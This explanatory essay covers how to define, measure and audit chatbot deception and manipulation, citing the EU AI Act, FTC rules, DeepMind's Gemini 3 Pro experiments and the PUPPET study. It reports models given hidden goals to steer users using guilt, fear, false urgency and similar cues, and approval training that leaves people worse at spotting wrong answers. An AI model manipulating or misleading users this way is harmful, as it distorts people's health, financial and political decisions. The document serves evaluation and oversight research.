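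On Machery's account, the woman's attitude to the tablets has become worse, and if she says she feels fine about them, she is mistaken about herself. But this doesn't settle whether the chatbot deceived her, because the theory is about attitudes, not whether the tablets contain lead. A true warning and a false one could leave her with the same trait. The most serious objection to the account is that a trait summarises what someone tends to do without explaining it. A researcher who wants to know why she avoids the packet still has to find out which of the beliefs or feelings behind this the chatbot changed.

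### Defining belief by action

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* proposes defining belief by how people act rather than by what they say and judge. Some AI researchers define belief this way for practical reasons. In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) use to classify deception research in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. Under this definition, an AI deceives a person about a claim if it intentionally causes the person's decision, the person believes the claim, the claim is false, and the AI does not believe it. A person believes a claim if they act as though they had observed that it was true, and would act differently if they observed that it was false.

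Under this definition, acting on a false claim doesn't always count as believing it. The woman avoids the tablets as though she had seen the lead. If she would start taking them after watching a laboratory test find no lead, she believes the chatbot's claim, and the chatbot may have deceived her, despite her denials. If she would still avoid them, her behaviour doesn't depend on whether they contain lead, so it doesn't show that she believes they do. Rozin's participants hesitated even though they had watched the sugar go into the bottle, so they don't count as believing that it was cyanide. That seems right and matches what Gendler says about them.

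The definition gives stranger results when precautions are cheap. Suppose another customer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the tablets contain lead. Replacing the packet costs £4, and she would pay £1,000 to avoid the harm lead might do. Her expected loss from taking the tablets is £50, so she throws them away, as she would at any probability above 0.4 per cent. She acts as she would if she knew the tablets contained lead, and she would keep them if she knew they didn't. So under the definition she believes the claim, even though she thinks it is 95 per cent likely to be false. If the chatbot raised her estimate from almost nothing to 5 per cent, it misled her, but it is misleading to report that it convinced her.

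A behavioural measure can also miss people who are completely convinced. If a man believes a chatbot's lie that a tablet is safe but can't afford the tablet, the lie doesn't change what he buys. Starace and colleagues say that a belief is "unidentifiable" from behaviour when a person would respond in the same way whether the claim was true or false. Researchers could capture his belief by counting his survey answer as behaviour, but they would then need to know whether the answer was sincere.

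Conflicting actions are also a problem for Ward and colleagues' definition, under which nobody can believe a claim and its opposite at the same time. The woman acts as though the tablets are clean when she advises her sister and as though they aren't when she goes to bed, so whether she counts as believing they're clean depends on which decision the researcher looks at.

Recording a probability alongside each action deals with much of this. The customer who threw away her packet would answer 5 per cent, and the man who couldn't afford the tablet might say he was 90 per cent sure it was safe. For the woman with the packet in her drawer, researchers would report a low probability and a consequential change in behaviour. They would count her among the people the chatbot influenced, but not among those who believed its claim.

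## Auditing an AI system for misleading its users

An auditor checking whether a chatbot misleads people has less freedom than a researcher to define "misleads", because a law or an official code usually sets the definition. The European and American definitions differ and call for different measures.

### What an auditor has to show

The strictest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some systems outright. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, deploy or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim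 or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

To show that an AI system affected users' decisions, an auditor needs a behavioural measure and a control group, because only a comparison can show what people would otherwise have decided. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options and the risks and benefits of each, so the auditor also needs to test what users know. For example, she could ask customers with insomnia what a sleeping tablet might do to them and what else they could try. A rise in liking for the tablet would prove very little, and even a false belief may not be enough if it doesn't affect anyone's decision.

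Harm is harder to show, because researchers can't seriously injure volunteers to test a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues give this as their main reason for measuring milder outcomes. An auditor would have to combine evidence that the chatbot changes beliefs with evidence of the harm those beliefs cause. For example, if an experiment found that the chatbot made more people think they could take the tablet with alcohol, doctors could estimate how many of them would end up in hospital.

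The Commission requires only a likely effect on the average member of the targeted group, as in European consumer law, not proof that anyone has already decided differently. It notes in its guidelines that the consumer-law test is not statistical, so no particular percentage of misled users decides a case. It also cites a European court ruling that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

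A chatbot that occasionally gets things wrong may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. A chatbot used by a company selling sleeping tablets is less likely to, because the Commission is stricter about sensitive subjects such as health. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about six months later no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. No case had therefore shown what evidence a regulator would accept.

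The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". Testing for deception in this sense requires a measure of belief and a standard of truth, but not evidence that anyone acted on the false beliefs. The code also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. This risk covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so measures of both are relevant.

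The code is unusually specific about method. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples and calculations of statistical power. Companies must generally run their own tests and also bring in independent evaluators, who must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also allow enough time, which the code puts at 20 working days or more for most evaluations. Twenty working days would be too short for a study that follows up with participants a month later.

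The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. It treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose (FTC, 1983). The FTC need not show that anyone was deceived. When a company targets a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority.

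The FTC can determine what an explicit claim such as "this tablet is safe with alcohol" means without a survey. For an implied claim, it sometimes needs evidence of how people interpret the message, which can come from a controlled survey called a copy test. Suppose 42 per cent of people who see an advertisement say it conveyed that the tablet was safe with alcohol, compared with 12 per cent of those who see it without the disputed sentence. The second group's answers reflect guessing and existing assumptions, so the sentence accounts for about 30 percentage points.

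A copy test measures what people understood, which may differ from what they believe. A woman told that her own-brand tablets contained lead could report that claim accurately while rejecting it. The method also depends on everyone seeing the same message, but a chatbot words its answers differently for each customer. An auditor could instead randomly assign people to the real chatbot or to one instructed not to make the disputed claim.

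An American auditor might not need a behavioural measure for the sleeping tablet, because the FTC presumes that claims about health, safety and cost are material. For less obvious claims, it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey or proof that people pay more for products with the advertised feature. The FTC (2016) restated the same test for advertising that people may not recognise as advertising, which seems to cover a chatbot that presents its recommendation of a sponsored tablet as neutral.

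### DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues came close to a full audit, although they set out to measure manipulation rather than false beliefs. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group read one-sided cards. The other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds. For the second group, they told the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. For the third, they told it to pursue its goal using specific manipulative tactics.

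In the policy studies, people rated their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. They could then agree to sign an anonymous petition and donate some of their bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and could stake a small extra bonus on their strategy for a chance to double it. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, and could then ask to see a health adviser or pay for a trial.

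The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People "flipped" if they crossed the scale's midpoint to the side the cards or chatbot favoured. Their belief "strengthened" if they began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 or more. These cut-offs make the results easy to read but discard a lot of information. For example, a move from 48 to 52 counts as a flip, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

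The table gives the percentage of people who showed each outcome. The last column shows which of the two chatbot groups differed detectably from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 | Both |
| Policy: strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 | Both |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | Both |
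| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| Finance: flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 | Both |
| Finance: strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Both |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 | Neither |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 | Both |
| Health: flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 | Told to manipulate |
| Health: strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Hidden goal (lower) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 | Neither |
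| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 | Neither |

The chatbot changed preferences most in finance. It changed actions much less than preferences, and only two of the six actions differed detectably from the control group's.

After talking to the manipulative chatbot, more people flipped on health (55 per cent) than on policy (49 per cent). King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true when the chatbot is compared with the cards. Health came last because its cards were so persuasive. They were presented as reviews from other users, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the policy cards summarised search results. Less persuasive health cards could have changed the ranking. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the different cards may explain part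 of the result. They also suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it stiff, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

An auditor should count only actions that match the chatbot's goal. In finance and health, people acted on their own final choice, so a person who resisted the chatbot and bought the rival supplement seems to count the same as one who bought the supplement it promoted.

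People in India differed from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every outcome, and Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one place may not apply elsewhere. But these tests combined the chatbot groups with the control group, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign or pay regardless of what they had read. To show that the chatbot's effect varied by country, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

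None of the outcomes shows that Gemini misled anyone. The version the researchers told not to deceive people was almost as persuasive on policy as the manipulative one, and its claims may have been true. A few factual questions would have helped. For example, in Britain and the United States, the description of the risky fund warned that the fund could lose 25 per cent or more in a bad year, so the researchers could have asked people afterwards how much it might lose.

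### Why reading the transcripts is not enough

Auditing a chatbot by scoring what it writes is faster and cheaper than running experiments on people. This measures the chatbot's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative cues, but not its efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it.

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning outsiders, encouraging people to doubt their surroundings, and encouraging them to doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions had very similar effects on policy views and actions. The largest difference was in flips, at about 4 percentage points,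 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 10. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue. It may also have made Gemini somewhat more persuasive, but it clearly did not triple the chatbot's effect.

People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model's cues appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when the cues maligned outsiders or cast doubt on people's surroundings. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear puts people off. Researchers would have to assign cues at random to test whether it does.

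The scoring was also unreliable in difficult cases, so counts of manipulative cues depend heavily on who or what does the counting. The language model that searched for cues was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human judges on only 57 per cent of a harder set. On a small sample, experts' agreement with the model was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with ordinary people was −0.05, so ordinary people matched the experts no better than the model did.

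Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether such scores predict changes in belief. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with the model for at least five turns. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, and a benign hidden aim or none in the others. The researchers also varied whether the model had personal details about the user. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

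The researchers then scored every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was detectably related to how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.137. The other eight correlations were within 0.05 of zero. With this many people, the true correlations are unlikely to be much beyond 0.1 in either direction, so this is good evidence that those eight scores are nearly useless for predicting belief change. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still recognise manipulative language, as they were designed to.

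Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating. The researchers gave them the conversation and the first rating, and the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that success may come from the first rating alone, because it limits how far someone can move. The predictions were also too imprecise to show whether a particular person had changed their mind. GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of the real changes, which was about 22. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may predict better.

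A language model can also play the user, which would let an auditor run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. But there is reason to expect simulated users to overstate a chatbot's effect. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it was given only a hidden goal. They think this probably happened because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones.

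The other reason comes from the predictions in PUPPET. People's beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. The evidence is mixed, however, since DeepSeek's prediction of 3.2 was almost exactly right and GPT-4o's prediction of 2.0 was too low. Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that models systematically underestimate how much people change, but two of their four models overestimated it. Predicting a change is also a different task from acting out a conversation, and simulated users in the DeepMind study at least ranked the two sets of instructions correctly. Simulated users are probably most useful for finding bad behaviour that the auditor can then test on people.

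### Planning the audit

Suppose a regulator orders an audit of the sleeping-tablet chatbot. Before anyone talks to the chatbot, the auditor should work with a pharmacist to list true and false statements about the tablet. The list should cover facts the chatbot might leave out, such as what happens if someone takes the tablet after drinking alcohol.

She then has to choose the control group, which depends on what the regulator wants to know. Comparison with people who chat about pets would show the chatbot's total effect. Comparison with people who use the same chatbot without its instruction to sell would show how much that instruction adds. For the European ban, the most relevant comparison is probably with whatever customers would otherwise have used, such as a search engine or the leaflet in the packet. If she has the budget for two control groups, a good choice would be to give one an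 accurate leaflet and the other the chatbot without its sales instruction. She should test the chatbot exactly as customers meet it, and separately test a version with fewer safeguards to see what it might do if somebody removed them.

The auditor should choose one main outcome and publish it before collecting data. A good choice would be the share of the false statements that a participant thinks are more likely true than not. Participants should also rate the true statements, so that the auditor can measure discernment. These questions should come before any about the chatbot, and the usual survey precautions against polite or careless answers apply. An IAT would add little because its scores predict behaviour weakly.

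The auditor should next measure an action that matches the belief. If the false claim is that a particular tablet is safe, she should offer that tablet at its normal price and count only purchases of it. She can then cancel the orders and refund the money so that nobody takes a dangerous product.

A month later, she should ask both groups about the same facts, using some new statements, and give them another chance to order. She should include people who seemed unaffected the first time.

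She should also name in advance the groups she is worried about, such as people over 75 or people who have slept badly for years. American and European rules both take into account the groups a company targets, so an average across all adults could miss an effect on the people who matter most. Comparing subgroups requires a much larger sample than the main comparison, because detecting a difference between the chatbot's effects on two equal halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

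Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and correcting anything false. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, with a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A good debriefing removes the false beliefs, so the auditor can't use a follow-up to measure whether they would have lasted. Delaying the debriefing by a month would leave people misinformed about their health. The delay is easier to defend when the product is invented and nobody can buy it. If the product is a real tablet, the auditor should correct people at once and use the follow-up to check that the correction lasted.

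The auditor also needs to know whether her study legally counts as research. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but the European Commission says this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An experiment on a shop's actual customers could therefore have to meet the Act's requirements, even if it is meant to protect those customers.

### How many people the audit needs

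The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting (δ), the standard deviation of the scores (σ), and the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For two equal groups, the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In PUPPET, the average change in belief was 3.3 points and the standard deviation was about 22. With those figures,

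2 × 7.84 × 484 ÷ 10.89 = 697

So the auditor needs about 700 people per group, or 1,400 for a chatbot and one control group. The 3.3-point figure includes people who talked to a harmless version of the model, so it is a guide to plausible effect sizes, not an estimate of a deceptive chatbot's effect. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or about 2,800 per group. If she needs 700 people at the follow-up and expects 82 per cent to return, as in Kim and colleagues' study of American partisans, she would need to start with about 850.

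Detecting an effect on purchases takes far more people, because few customers buy anything. If the small difference in paid trials in the supplement study (11.0 against 9.7 per cent) is real, researchers would need about 8,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The study had just over 1,000. An auditor with a limited budget might therefore make the belief measure her main outcome and report purchases with a confidence interval, without expecting a conclusive result from them.

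### Why "no significant effect" does not mean safe

If the tablet's manufacturer ran an audit with 100 people per group, and the chatbot really did raise false belief by 3.3 points, the study would have only about an 18 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. More than four times out of five, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant evidence of harm, and a careless study would be more likely to produce this result than a thorough one.

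An equivalence test presumes that the chatbot's effect is unacceptably large unless there is enough evidence to reject that. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable effect, and then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the chatbot's effect. If the whole interval lies inside the margin in both directions, she can conclude that any effect is acceptably small. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two tests, one at each end, each with a 5 per cent risk of error. An auditor who only worries about increases in false belief can use just the upper end, which makes it a non-inferiority test.

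The table shows three imaginary audits with a margin of 3 points and a standard deviation of 22.

| People per group | Rise in false belief | 90% confidence interval | Statistically significant? | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | −2.6 to 7.6 | No | Not shown |
| 700 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

The first audit found no significant effect, but the true effect could be more than twice the margin. The third found a significant effect that is small enough to pass. Auditors using an ordinary significance test would have passed the first chatbot and failed the third.

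In the supplement study, the manipulative chatbot's effect on paid trials was 1.3 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from about −0.8 to 3.5. Although the effect was far from statistically significant, an auditor who had set a limit of 2 points could not have said that the chatbot was safe, because the interval extends above that limit.

A company could still cheat by choosing a generous margin, so somebody else should set it before the study begins. A tighter margin requires more participants. If the chatbot has no effect, the one-sided version of the test needs about 670 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a 3-point margin, and about 6,000 with a 1-point margin.

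The choice also depends on the harm and on how many people use the product. An average rise of 3 points could come from 3 people in 100 going from complete disbelief to complete belief. If the chatbot has 10 million customers and the false claim is that the tablet is safe with alcohol, that would put 300,000 people in danger. For a claim like that, the auditor should set a separate limit on the share of people who end up believing it. Neither limit would be a legal threshold, because the EU guidelines and the FTC statement don't set a percentage.

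### What developers measure now

Google DeepMind has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. King describes the level as a way to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro included early results from the experiments on people, and the later paper added the cue counts and a fuller breakdown by subject and country. King warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in ordinary life. The company plans to study audio, video, images and models that act on a user's behalf. It has released its materials so that others can run the same tests.

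According to Akbulut and colleagues, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in documents such as model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Such a document may mention a risk without measuring it, so readers should check whether there was a control group, how many people were tested and whether anyone checked what those people believed. A score from simulated conversations alone can't show whether a model misleads people.

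DeepMind's tests are mainly about misuse, so whenever people talked to the model, the researchers had given it a hidden goal. The tests therefore don't show how often Gemini misleads people who just want an answer. The closest evidence comes from simulated conversations in which the researchers told the model to help the user reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in only 1.9 per cent of its replies. But a model can give people false beliefs without using any of the eight cues. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training of a model for human approval can make people worse at spotting its wrong answers. To audit an everyday chatbot for this, researchers would have to let people ask their own questions, without telling the chatbot to persuade them, and then check whether its answers left them with false beliefs.
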